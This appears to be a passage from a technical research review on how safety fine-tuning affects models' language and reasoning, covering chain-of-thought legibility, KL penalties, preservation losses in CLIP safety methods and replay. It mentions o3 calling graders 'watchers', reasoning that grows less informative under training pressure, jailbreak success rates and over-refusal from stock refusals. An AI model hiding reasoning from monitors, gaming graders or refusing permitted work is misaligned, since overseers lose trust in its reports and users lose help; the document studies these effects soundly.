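The evidence from Anthropic's models is even harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Training may therefore have accidentally rewarded readable reasoning in these models. Redwood Research suspects that other influences mattered more. For example, a model may not distinguish clearly between its private reasoning and its answers, in which case rewards for well-written answers would also change its reasoning.

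Schoen takes Claude's readable reasoning as a sign of such pressure, whether deliberate or not. Nostalgebraist objects that this makes the theory impossible to test, because illegible reasoning counts as evidence that models drift by default, and legible reasoning counts as evidence that the company did something to prevent it. This is a fair criticism of comparisons between different companies' finished models, but it applies much less to the changes across o3's checkpoints, which could have turned out otherwise.

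The o3 case also shows that training on the reasoning text does not always make it more readable. If Schoen is right, OpenAI's safety SFT made o3 repeat itself more, while DeepSeek used SFT on clear examples to make R1 easier to read. The choice of examples may explain the difference. Training pressure on reasoning can also make it less informative about what a model is doing, even when it remains readable.

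### The missing comparison

To find out what safety training does to reasoning, a developer could make several copies of one checkpoint from the end of capability training and vary the further training each copy gets. All copies that are trained further would get the same number of examples and updates.

| Further training | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| None | How the model wrote before safety training |
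| SFT on safety examples, including their reasoning | The total effect of safety SFT |
| SFT on the same examples, scoring only the final answers | Whether imitating the reasoning causes the change |
| SFT on harmless examples with reasoning by the same writer | Whether safety content matters, or any extra SFT would do the same |
| SFT on the safety examples with reasoning rewritten in plain English | Whether the model picks up odd text from its examples |

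All the copies would then answer the same questions, most of them unrelated to safety. The researchers would keep both right and wrong answers, count repeated phrases and unusual words, and ask people what words such as "watchers" refer to in each passage. They would need several runs of each kind, because Sullivan and Koller's small models developed different habits from one run to the next.

Two more copies could be trained with reinforcement learning for safety, one rewarded only for its answers and the other for its reasoning as well. That would separate the two parts of deliberative alignment, which the comparison between o3's checkpoints cannot do. OpenAI already has a suitable o3 checkpoint. Researchers elsewhere could run a smaller version of the experiment on an open model, where they could see all the reasoning and control how the model runs.

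## What does a KL penalty hold in place?

A KL penalty keeps a model writing text that is also likely under the reference model. The penalty is large for gibberish but can be very small for a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. It is common in reward training, and some researchers also add it to SFT.

### The objective and its solution

Reward training with a KL penalty maximises

J(π) = E_π[ r(x) ] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

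where π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model and r(x) is the reward for a text x. The number β sets the price of moving away from the reference model. The model with the highest score is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each text's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof, which rewrites the objective as

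J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every model, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

A task reward alone doesn't constrain the choice between wordings that earn the same reward. With a KL penalty added, the optimal model gives those wordings the same relative probabilities as the reference model does.

The KL penalty also limits drift, which reward training alone does not do, as Sullivan and Koller proved. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal model under the penalty never makes a text less than exp(−1/β) times as probable as it was before training, so their drift measure can rise by at most 1/β on the training prompts. This limit is loose, since at β = 0.1 an ordinary sentence could still become about 22,000 times less probable.

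These results assume that training reaches the exact solution and that the reward stays fixed, which it did not in the translation game.

### From melodies to language models

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, used this objective to improve a network that wrote melodies. The network had learned to predict the next note, but its tunes wandered. They rewarded it for following rules of music theory and penalised it for departing from a frozen copy of the original. They doubted that the rules fully described good music, so they wanted the network to keep most of what it had learned from real melodies. Listeners found the new tunes more pleasing than the original network's.

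*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the penalty to GPT-2, a large language model. People chose the best of four continuations of a story, and a second model, trained to predict their choices, supplied the reward. The penalty kept the text varied and close to text on which the reward model was accurate. It also had to keep the stories coherent and on topic, because the researchers had asked people to judge only the style. When the researchers allowed a larger KL divergence, GPT-2 earned more reward but wrote less naturally.

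Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explained why the penalty is needed even if the reward is perfect. Without it, the model that maximizes reward writes only the highest-scoring text. The penalty makes training resemble updating a belief, where the reference model gives the starting probabilities and the reward acts as evidence that raises some and lowers others. Fluency and variety survive because the starting probabilities already reflect them.

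### A worked example

Suppose a model can send one of three messages about a picture. One is accurate, one is fluent but misleading, and one is a gibberish code that happens to work best with the listener. The table applies the formula to this case.

| Message | Reward | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate sentence | 0.6 | 90% | 87% | 31% | about 0% |
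| Fluent but misleading sentence | 0.9 | 9.9% | 13% | 68% | 40% |
| Gibberish code | 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 60% |

At β = 0.1, for example, the three weights are

0.90 · e⁶ ≈ 363, 0.099 · e⁹ ≈ 802 and 0.001 · e¹⁰ ≈ 22.

Dividing each by their sum, about 1,187, gives the percentages. This moderate penalty blocks the gibberish but makes the misleading sentence the most common message. The same happens for every β between about 0.022 and 0.136. A penalty of β = 1 keeps the accurate sentence most common but prevents nearly all learning, since the average reward rises only from 0.63 to 0.64.

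The penalty on a message also depends on how many of its words are unusual. If the reference model would write "punk" instead of "child" one time in a thousand, always writing "punk" adds a penalty of β ln 1000, or about 6.9β. A message of 12 tokens that are all equally unlikely gets 12 times that penalty. The penalty therefore works better against structural drift than against semantic drift of a single word. Pragmatic drift may add almost no penalty, because the reference model would be likely to produce a sentence like "Mike has a hat" and the penalty does not apply to the listener.

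### Fluent text with the wrong content

In an extreme real case at OpenAI, a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward while the training still pulled the model towards natural language. Ziegler and colleagues had told people to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening of the story. They described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

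The penalty also allowed a less dramatic change when the reward had the right sign. Models trained for summarisation copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that the people rating the summaries used copying as a quick check of accuracy. Copying kept the summaries truthful, so this was not semantic drift, but the researchers had wanted the model to do more than copy.

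In the picture-guessing game, too, a KL penalty prevented most of the structural damage, yet people understood the messages less well than before training.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward contains enormous errors often enough, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty and still be no more useful than the reference model. The reward models they examined did not seem to make such errors, so the result is a warning about future rewards.

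### Ordinary text can still disappear

The usual penalty, KL(π‖π₀), charges little for abandoning text that the reference model often wrote, as in the earlier example with "Sorry" and "Sure".

*ARMOR* (2026) describes how a model can settle on a few "shortcut" answers while incurring little KL penalty, provided the reference model sometimes gives them too. In its experiments, a penalty strong enough to keep training stable also stopped the model from improving. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that models trained with this penalty, or with none, forgot earlier abilities and solved fewer problems when allowed several attempts. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence helped because the model then had to keep rehearsing the reference model's text.

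Real training can lose variety among equally rewarded texts, even though the exact solution preserves it, because the model learns from samples. Once a model has almost stopped writing a certain kind of answer, that answer rarely appears in the samples, so training has little chance to restore it.

A stock refusal could be a shortcut of this kind. If the reference model refuses a borderline request half the time, a model that always refuses it incurs a KL penalty of only 0.69 · β. A small safety reward could outweigh that penalty, so the penalty may do little to prevent over-refusal on such requests.

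### The choice of prompts

A KL penalty directly constrains the model only on the prompts used to calculate it. If researchers added one to DirectRefusal training and calculated it on the same 1,000 harmful questions, it would oppose the refusals that the training is meant to teach and would not directly protect answers to mathematics problems. Some protection might carry over because the model uses the same weights for both, but the training objective does not require it.

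*Would this change your answer?* (2026) separates the two sets of prompts. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict how changes to a question would affect its own answers. If the training also changed those answers, the model would learn to describe an older version of itself. In a preliminary experiment, they therefore used SFT for the predictions and calculated the KL penalty on general chat data. The model's behaviour on ordinary prompts stayed almost the same.

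A similar design for safety would train the model to refuse harmful requests and calculate the KL penalty on harmless prompts about recipes, equations and killing a computer process. Someone would still have to choose prompts that represent what the model should keep.

### Faults in the reference model

A KL penalty can only keep a model close to its reference model, whatever the reference model is like. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can be close to its reference model without being close to the person the reference model was trained to imitate. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, but a model trained to imitate that person takes it one time in a thousand. A fine-tuned model that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person.

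Cohen and colleagues expect a KL penalty to be least effective in unfamiliar situations. A model trained to imitate a person cannot rule out many actions in a situation it has never seen, so it gives some probability to things the person would never do. Reward training can then make those actions common while incurring only a modest KL penalty. The proof concerns an idealised predictor, for which more training data helps only extremely slowly. They also fine-tuned a real language model and found a milder version of the problem.

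A KL penalty can also hold in place drift that has already happened. OpenAI's o3 was using "watchers" and "scoreboard" for graders before its safety training. A penalty that used this version of o3 as its reference would make those meanings harder to train away.

The penalty also resists improvements. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, trained two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics and programming, using SFT with penalties of different strengths (β). They then measured behaviours such as refusing harmful requests, telling the truth and following instructions. As β rose from 0 to 0.5, the average change from the original models fell from 4.68 to 2.29 percentage points, and the penalty reversed some of the beneficial changes along with the harmful ones.

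A KL penalty can also make the intended task harder to learn. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), researchers used one to try to stop a Qwen model from picking up malicious behaviour during SFT. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 5 cut the rate of misaligned replies from 26% to 4%, but increased the loss of task accuracy from 0.7 to 12.3 points. In safety fine-tuning, the task is to learn refusals, so a strong penalty could reduce safety in the same way.

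### Six objectives compared

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, tested whether a KL penalty preserves safety when a model learns something harmless. They used questions about school mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, with training budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens. All runs used low-rank updates, and only the training objective changed:

- SFT imitated the example answers.
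- DPO (direct preference optimisation) taught the model to prefer a good answer to a bad or unsafe one.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) combined SFT with a comparison of the same kind.
- Conditional fine-tuning put a marker for safe or unsafe behaviour before each prompt.
- Inoculation prompting added explicit requests for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model would link such behaviour to those requests.
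- KL-regularised fine-tuning added a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001.

The penalty helped most clearly with personality. The models answered questions designed to reveal Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic traits. After SFT, these traits changed little at small token budgets but became clearly stronger at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. With the KL penalty or ORPO, the models showed no significant change at any budget.

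The results for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, are less clear. The table shows how often five kinds of attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the training budgets.

| Objective | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO | 9.1% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
| ORPO | 6.8% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
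| Conditional | 9.5% | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| Inoculation | 10.1% | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |
| KL penalty | 11.5% | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty substantially reduces the growth in vulnerability at larger budgets. But on mathematics, the penalty had the highest average vulnerability of the six methods across all budgets, and its gap from SFT exceeds the margins of error. On the other subjects, the differences are too small to separate the methods. Averaging over all budgets could hide a benefit that appears only late in training, but these averages give no reason to expect the penalty to protect against jailbreaks in general.

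The coefficient may have been too small. Elcock and colleagues used values 50 to 500 times as large, though differences in how the two groups scaled their losses could make the numbers hard to compare. Neither experiment trained on safety data or measured drift in wording.

### Why some reasoning training drops the penalty

One original purpose of the penalty was to keep the model's text within the range where a learned reward model gives accurate scores. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that the penalty isn't needed for this purpose when a program checks the final answer against fixed rules. Removing the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model.

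*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, drops the penalty for another reason. Its developers considered the restriction unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from where it started. But they noticed that overly long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words. They traced part of the problem to a loss that gave each token less weight in longer answers, so they weighted all tokens equally. Their full set of changes raised the score on a mathematics contest from 30 to 50, but they did not report the effect of removing the penalty separately.

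Shen and colleagues also trained without a KL penalty in their experiments on forgetting. But *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training on spatial questions about videos easily collapsed without one, and that even a penalty with a coefficient of β = 0.0001 prevented this. The researchers think the collapse may be specific to their task.

Theory gives one reason a tiny penalty might matter. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when every answer earns either 1 or 0, the solution for a very small β is close to the reference model with its failures removed. With β at exactly zero, every model that always succeeds scores equally well, including one that reasons in gibberish.

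The arguments for dropping the penalty are about accuracy and compute, not about whether the model's language stays readable. They are also weaker in safety training, where the reward often comes from a learned classifier that can misjudge unusual text.

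## What do preservation losses protect?

A preservation loss penalises a model for changing outputs or internal representations that the developers choose in advance, but other abilities can still change. The clearest evidence comes from models that connect text with images, because researchers have fine-tuned these for safety with preservation losses and then tested abilities that the losses did not cover.

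### One dog and all dogs

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) taught image generators to draw one particular subject, such as someone's pet, from three to five photos. Every photo was captioned with a rare token and the ordinary class word, for example "a [V] dog", so that the model could use what it already knew about dogs. But because every caption included the word "dog", the model began to associate it with this one animal as training went on, and slowly forgot how to draw other dogs.

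Ruiz and colleagues called this language drift, a term they took from research on language models. It is closest to semantic drift, since the model still produces good pictures but "dog" covers far less than it does for people. Unlike in the translation game, the image generator takes the word as input but doesn't produce it.

To counter the drift, they had the original model draw about 1,000 pictures of "a dog" and trained on these alongside the photos. An image generator of this type learns to recover a clean image from a noisy one, so the loss is

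E[ w · ‖x̂(noisy x, "a [V] dog") − x‖² + λw′ · ‖x̂(noisy x_pr, "a dog") − x_pr‖² ].

Here x is a photo of the pet, x_pr is a picture drawn by the original model, and x̂ is the fine-tuned model's estimate of the image without noise. The weights w and w′ depend on the amount of noise. The second term is the preservation loss, and λ sets its strength. This loss is a form of replay because it trains the model on its own earlier output. Ruiz and colleagues report that the loss counters the drift and keeps the pictures varied.

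In *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance* (2025), replacing the model's own pictures with outside photos of people failed to preserve the class and left visible faults in the images, because the photos differed too much from what the model had originally generated for the class word. Even with the model's own pictures, the preservation loss made images of ordinary members of the class worse on some datasets, according to *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024).

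*SingleInsert* (2023) gives a class word such as "face" to both the fine-tuned model and a frozen copy, and penalises any difference between their outputs, so it needs no stored pictures. This loss, like DreamBooth's, covers only the class word. If training on a dog also changed how the model draws cats, neither loss would directly penalise that change.

### Moving unsafe captions and holding safe ones

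Safety fine-tuning of CLIP needs broader protection, because other systems use CLIP to search for images, classify them and encode prompts. *Safe-CLIP* used 165,000 sets of four items: a real photo, its caption, an unsafe rewrite of the caption by a language model, and an image generated from the rewrite. The real photos and captions came from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes.

Let T and V be the text and image encoders in training, and T₀ and V₀ their frozen originals. A safe caption is t and a safe image v, and stars mark the unsafe versions. The cosine similarity cos(a, b) is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In their simplest form, the two kinds of loss are

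L_redirect = −(1/N) Σ [ cos(T(t*), T₀(t)) + cos(V(v*), V₀(v)) ]

L_preserve = −(1/N) Σ [ cos(T(t), T₀(t)) + cos(V(v), V₀(v)) ].

The redirection loss pulls each unsafe item towards where the original model placed its safe partner, while the preservation loss holds each safe item where it was. Redirection deliberately makes the model encode unsafe input incorrectly, so that change is not language drift. Drift would be an accidental change in how the model encodes everything else.

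Each kind of loss also has a contrastive term, which compares items across a batch. For an unsafe caption i it is

−ln [ exp(cos(T(t*ᵢ), V₀(vᵢ))/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(T(t*ᵢ), V₀(vⱼ))/τ) ],

where τ controls how sharply the term separates good matches from bad ones. It pulls the caption towards its partner's image and pushes it away from all the other safe images in the batch. The contrastive preservation term does the same for safe captions and their own images.

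*Safe-CLIP* seemed to preserve and even improve CLIP's abilities on its own test data. Given a safe image, the fine-tuned model ranked the right caption first 45.3% of the time, compared with 39.8% for the original. But the test images came from COCO, the same source as the training images.

Yousaf and colleagues later retrained Safe-CLIP under the same settings as their own method, SafeR-CLIP, and tested both on zero-shot classification, where a model chooses the category name that best fits a picture, without training on that set of categories. The 11 datasets included animals, flowers, cars and textures. In the table, "matching" is how often a safe caption retrieved its own image first in tests on data like the training data.

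| Model | Matching | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 36.8% | 74.3% |
| Preservation losses only | 54.5% | 67.3% |
| Safe-CLIP | 49.1% | 52.2% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 52.0% | 60.2% |

Safe-CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was 22 points below the original model's, despite the preservation losses. On the dataset of 102 kinds of flowers, accuracy fell from 77.7% to 43.6%.

The second row shows that the preservation losses caused some of this damage. Without any safety training, they lowered the model's zero-shot accuracy by 7 points while making it much better at matching. The formulas suggest why. The cosine term starts at its best possible value because the model is still identical to its frozen copy, but the contrastive term has room to improve because the original model can still get better at matching COCO captions to COCO photos. The contrastive term therefore gives the model a new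 task, and learning it probably reduced accuracy on flowers and cars.

### The gun and the cake

The other 15 points disappeared when Yousaf and colleagues added Safe-CLIP's redirection losses. The researchers attribute this drop to how the targets for these losses are chosen. Safe-CLIP pairs each unsafe caption with one fixed safe caption, and many of the pairs match badly. Besides pairing the gun and the child with a cake, the training data pairs a caption about a man stealing from a grocery store's cash register with one about a snowboarder in the air.

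A bad match can move the unsafe caption much further than necessary, and the contrastive term can then push it away from better matches in the same batch. For the gun caption, "A kid sitting at a table with some food" would keep the child and the table, but Safe-CLIP would push the gun caption away from that caption if it appeared in the same batch.

SafeR-CLIP makes three changes. It first replaces the contrastive redirection term with one that compares only two captions. For an unsafe image, the new term is

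ln( 1 + exp( cos(V(v*), T₀(t*)) − cos(V(v*), T₀(t)) ) ).

This is small when the image is closer to its safe caption than to its unsafe one, and it does not push the image away from any other safe caption. The next change gives each unsafe caption a new partner, the safe caption in the whole dataset that the frozen model places nearest to it:

t̂ = argmax_t cos(T₀(t*), T₀(t)).

The last change is that training starts with the most similar pairs and adds harder ones later. The preservation losses are the same as Safe-CLIP's, so the 8-point recovery in zero-shot accuracy came entirely from changes to the safety training.

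Yousaf and colleagues added the changes one at a time. The middle columns show how often an unsafe item retrieved its safe counterpart first.

| Version | Unsafe caption to safe image | Unsafe image to safe caption | Zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-CLIP | 14.5% | 23.8% | 52.2% |
| With the two-caption comparison | 28.0% | 22.1% | 56.4% |
| With nearest safe captions as well | 27.9% | 25.0% | 58.6% |
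| With easier pairs first as well | 27.9% | 24.6% | 60.2% |

Using the nearest safe match added only 2.2 of the 8 points, though it is the most intuitive part of the method. More than half came from no longer pushing unsafe items away from other safe ones. These shares might change if the researchers added the parts in a different order. Averaging the two or three nearest captions to form the target did not help accuracy, and it made unsafe images less likely to retrieve the right safe caption.

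SafeR-CLIP is still 14 points below the original CLIP. The method also recovered only part of the loss on SigLIP, a similar model. SigLIP's zero-shot accuracy fell from 83.8% to 71.3% with Safe-CLIP's training and to 76.6% with SafeR-CLIP's.

Yousaf and colleagues also measured how far the weights had moved from the original model's after each pass through the data. SafeR-CLIP's weights stayed closer to the original than Safe-CLIP's in both encoders, and the researchers suspect that this is a key reason for its better accuracy. The two methods differ in several ways, so this comparison cannot confirm that. A fairer test would be to stop training Safe-CLIP once its weights had moved as far as SafeR-CLIP's and then compare the two models' accuracy.

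### Harmless items with the wrong label

A preservation loss also depends on correct labels, since it can only protect items that developers have marked as safe. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) points out that Safe-CLIP, an earlier model by some of the same researchers, treats everything generated for the unsafe half of its data as unsafe. But an image generated from a caption about fraud may show an ordinary office. Safe-CLIP's training would then move that image away from its proper position in the embedding space.

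The new dataset contains 195,000 sets, with separate safety labels for each generated caption and image. In 47.7% of the generated pairs, at least one of the two was safe, most often a harmless image made from an unsafe caption. The labels come from automatic classifiers. In a check of 1,000 pairs, people agreed with 86% of the caption labels and 81% of the image labels.

ShieldCLIP applies the preservation losses to every item labelled safe, real or generated. It redirects only unsafe items, so in a mixed pair it holds the safe side fixed and moves only the unsafe side. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on six datasets, with averages calculated from the published figures.

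| Dataset | Original CLIP | Safe-CLIP | SafeR-CLIP | ShieldCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images) | 94.5% | 87.6% | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images) | 60.7% | 61.1% | 61.5% | 64.0% |
| SUN-397 (scenes) | 63.6% | 54.2% | 58.4% | 61.8% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 88.1% | 74.8% | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 74.8% | 64.4% | 74.3% | 74.8% |
| Imagenette (10 easy classes) | 99.7% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
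| Average | 80.2% | 73.4% | 77.1% | 78.6% |

ShieldCLIP is closest to the original model on average, but it still loses almost 9 points on food. Safe-CLIP loses about 7 points on average in these tests, compared with 22 in the tests by Yousaf and colleagues. Only Caltech-101 appears in both sets of tests, so the apparent loss from safety training depends heavily on which abilities researchers measure.

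The separate labels also improved safety. When Poppi and colleagues went back to treating every generated item as unsafe, the share of unsafe captions that retrieved a harmful image rose from 3.5% to 14.1%. They did not measure classification accuracy in this comparison, so the better accuracy could come from the labels or from the new dataset, which includes 30,000 sets based on photos from outside COCO.

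Stronger preservation made the model less safe. With high weights on the preservation losses, 18.9% of unsafe captions retrieved a harmful image, compared with 3.5% at the chosen setting and 1.5% with high weights on redirection. But an image generator using the model produced images that matched their prompts slightly better.

Poppi and colleagues also tried training with cosine terms alone. Every unsafe image then retrieved a harmful caption, and the quality of generated pictures collapsed. The contrastive terms probably reduced Safe-CLIP's zero-shot accuracy somewhat, but removing them all made the results much worse.

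### The same place, different neighbours

A loss that holds each caption near its old position can still allow the relations between captions to change. Suppose the original model places "two golden retrievers" and "three golden retrievers" 20 degrees apart. If each moves 10 degrees towards the other, its cosine similarity with its old position is still 0.985, so the preservation loss is close to its best value. But the two captions now have the same representation, so the model can no longer distinguish two dogs from three.

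*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of damage in Stable Diffusion, an image generator that reads prompts with CLIP's text encoder. To remove sexual content, several safety methods fine-tune this encoder and freeze the part that draws the picture. Developers usually check the results with FID, which estimates how far a set of generated images is from real photographs, and CLIPScore, which measures how well each image fits its prompt overall.

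Neither measure checks details. In one example, an image missing the yellow beak the prompt asked for received a higher CLIPScore than a correct one. Yousaf and colleagues therefore used TIFA, a test in which another model answers about 25,800 questions on the objects, colours, numbers and positions in images made from about 4,100 prompts.

The table compares the original generator with four safety-tuned versions. DES is an earlier method that preserves harmless prompts one at a time, and SAGE is the researchers' extension of it. Attack success is how often prompts meant to produce sexual content succeeded. Lower is better for FID and attack success.

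| Method | TIFA | CLIPScore | FID | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 67.6% |
| Safe-CLIP | 60.1 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 38.1% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.7 | 22.4 | 32.3 | 35.1% |
| DES | 71.6 | 25.5 | 16.2 | 1.0% |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 26.4 | 15.9 | 1.2% |

DES improved the generator's FID but lowered its TIFA score by almost 5 points overall and by 13 points on questions about food. SafeR-CLIP's zero-shot classification accuracy was 8 points higher than Safe-CLIP's, but its TIFA score in the table is only 0.6 points higher.

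Different tests of the same method can give very different results. Poppi and colleagues measured an FID of 15.7 for Safe-CLIP, close to their 14.7 for the original generator, and 25.4 for SafeR-CLIP. The two groups used different numbers of images and probably different trained copies of Safe-CLIP. ShieldCLIP's image quality has been checked only with FID and a measure similar to CLIPScore, so its images may have damaged details that these measures would miss.

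SAGE adds two preservation losses that apply to groups of prompts. One compares the spread of their representations, which is

S = (1/B) Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

for B prompts with representations zᵢ and average z̄. The loss is max(0, S₀ − S), so it applies only when the spread falls below the original value S₀. The other loss takes each prompt's 15 nearest neighbours in the original model and rewards the new model for keeping the same pattern of similarities among them. Prompts about two dogs, three dogs and a cat should then stay in their old order of closeness.

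The spread loss alone raised DES's TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5, and the neighbour loss alone raised it to 76.0, almost the original level. Using both gave a score of 75.4 and slightly fewer successful attacks than the neighbour loss alone.

The neighbour loss can also restore what the safety training was meant to remove. Even harmless prompts have some connection to nudity in the original model, and a loss that preserves all the old relations preserves those connections too. In a smaller test, 4.3% of attacks succeeded with the plain version of the loss. Yousaf and colleagues reduced this to 1.1% by adding the representation of the word "nudity" to each new representation before comparing similarities. Developers therefore need to decide which relations to keep.

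Across 11 question types, those whose prompts lost more of their old neighbours under DES also had larger drops in TIFA (correlation −0.90). The gains from SAGE suggest that the change in relations between prompts at least partly caused these drops. SAGE was less successful on a newer version of Stable Diffusion, where TIFA fell by 3.4 points and 12.2% of attacks still succeeded.

### How much applies to text models

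None of these experiments trained a model that writes text. The closest ones put the safety-tuned image encoder into LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, and left its language model frozen. On harmless photos with unfamiliar objects, a word-overlap score for LLaVA's captions fell from 15.9 to 13.9 with Safe-CLIP and to 14.6 with SafeR-CLIP. The drops were modest, but a frozen language model is unlikely to lose its grammar, so these tests provide almost no evidence about structural drift.

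A change in representation can make fluent text false. For a picture of a sink full of what looked like blood, the original LLaVA's description mentioned blood and suggested that someone was injured. With ShieldCLIP's encoder, LLaVA described a red and white sink filled with water and a black spoon. Redirection is meant to produce this result, but the same mistake on a harmless picture would be a serious fault.

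Like a KL penalty, a preservation loss should directly protect only the kind of text it is computed on, so a loss on harmless chat would not directly protect mathematics. Developers can also constrain a language model's internal representations, but keeping the representation of a prompt unchanged may not be enough, because the model writes one token at a time and a small change early in a chain of thought can alter everything after it.

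The choice of safety target probably matters for text as well. DirectRefusal pairs 1,000 different harmful questions with the same short thought, an even more rigid pairing than the gun and the cake. Xie and colleagues recovered most of the lost reasoning accuracy by having the model reword the examples, without using a preservation loss. Safe-CLIP pushes away good alternatives, and SFT does something roughly similar, because raising the probability of one fixed refusal lowers the probability of other replies, including safe and helpful ones. The comparison is limited because a safe caption keeps part of the original meaning and a refusal usually keeps none.

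SAGE's measure of neighbours could help show whether a model that refuses to explain how to kill a computer process now interprets "kill" differently. Researchers could compare the prompt's nearest neighbours before and after safety training. A shift from questions about software to questions about violence would suggest a change in meaning, although prompts might also move closer together only because the model now refuses them all.

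## Does replay work better than the other methods?

Replay usually interferes less with new learning than a strong KL penalty does, but it doesn't always preserve as much of what the model already learned, and the two can work better together than either does alone. Replay mixes earlier or general data into the new training data to reinforce abilities the model might otherwise lose. Researchers have long used it to reduce forgetting in neural networks. They later tried it against language drift in communication games, and they now also use it when fine-tuning language models. Most work that combines replay with safety uses it to preserve safety while the model learns something else, rather than to preserve language during safety training.

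### Returning to human examples

Lewis and colleagues kept their negotiating agents close to English by having them imitate human dialogues between reward updates. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* named such methods supervised self-play and compared several schedules for them. In its main game, a speaker described a photo in English and a listener picked it out of a set of ten. The researchers wanted to know how well the listener would then understand descriptions written by people.

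Agents did best when they learned from all the human examples before they began to play. Agents that played first invented their own code, and later training on human examples corrected only the words that appeared in those examples. In a small game with ten words, this left different words with the same meaning.

Training on human examples only at the start was not enough, though. In the photo game, agents that never went back to the examples did much worse than agents that alternated between imitation and play. A round of play usually lowered the listener's score on human descriptions, and the next round of imitation raised it again. Task training kept pushing the agents' language to drift, so the imitation had to continue throughout.

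### Learning from a briefly trained teacher

Human examples may be scarce, or unlike the task. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* tried to do without them once the agents had learned English. Its method repeats a short cycle, shown here with the settings for the translation game:

1. Copy the current speaker, called the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the game for 4,000 updates.
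3. Have the teacher write messages, and train the student to imitate them for 200 updates.
4. Let the listener adapt to the student for 300 updates, then start again.

The idea comes from research on how a language changes as each generation learns it from the last. A student trained only briefly should learn the regular patterns in its teacher's language and miss the odd ones. The method was designed for the same purpose as replay, but it isn't strictly replay because the student learns from new text.

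The researchers compared it with supervised self-play in Lee and colleagues' French-to-German translation game, which goes through English. In the table, a lower fluency score means that a separate language model assigns the English a higher probability. The last column shows how often a separate model picked the right photo out of 20 using the English message.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | Fluency measure | Photo found |
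|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 29.4 | 15.7 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Second agent only | 29.4 | 22.0 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task only | 14.5 | 27.1 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Task and human data, weight 0.1 | 19.2 | 27.4 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Task and human data, weight 1 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Task and human data, weight 5 | 30.8 | 24.6 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.4 | 28.3 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

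Task training alone halved the English score. Lee and colleagues had seen a similar fall in agents trained with REINFORCE. These agents instead learned directly from the second agent's errors, so the drift is not specific to one learning rule.

With the right weight, human data stopped the drift without lowering the German score. Too little weight failed to protect the English, and too much lowered the German score by almost 3 points. Seeded iterated learning produced the best German and the most fluent English, but its messages identified photos no better than before the game, while agents that kept practising on human data improved slightly. Seeded iterated learning seems better at preventing structural drift than at improving the match between words and pictures.

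Neither method handled rare words well. For a man cooking burgers on a black grill, the agent trained by seeded iterated learning wrote "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue", and the one trained with human data wrote "a man doing the kind on a black barbecue". When 22 people compared translations, they clearly preferred those from both methods to those from task training alone, but the differences between the two methods were too small to be reliable.

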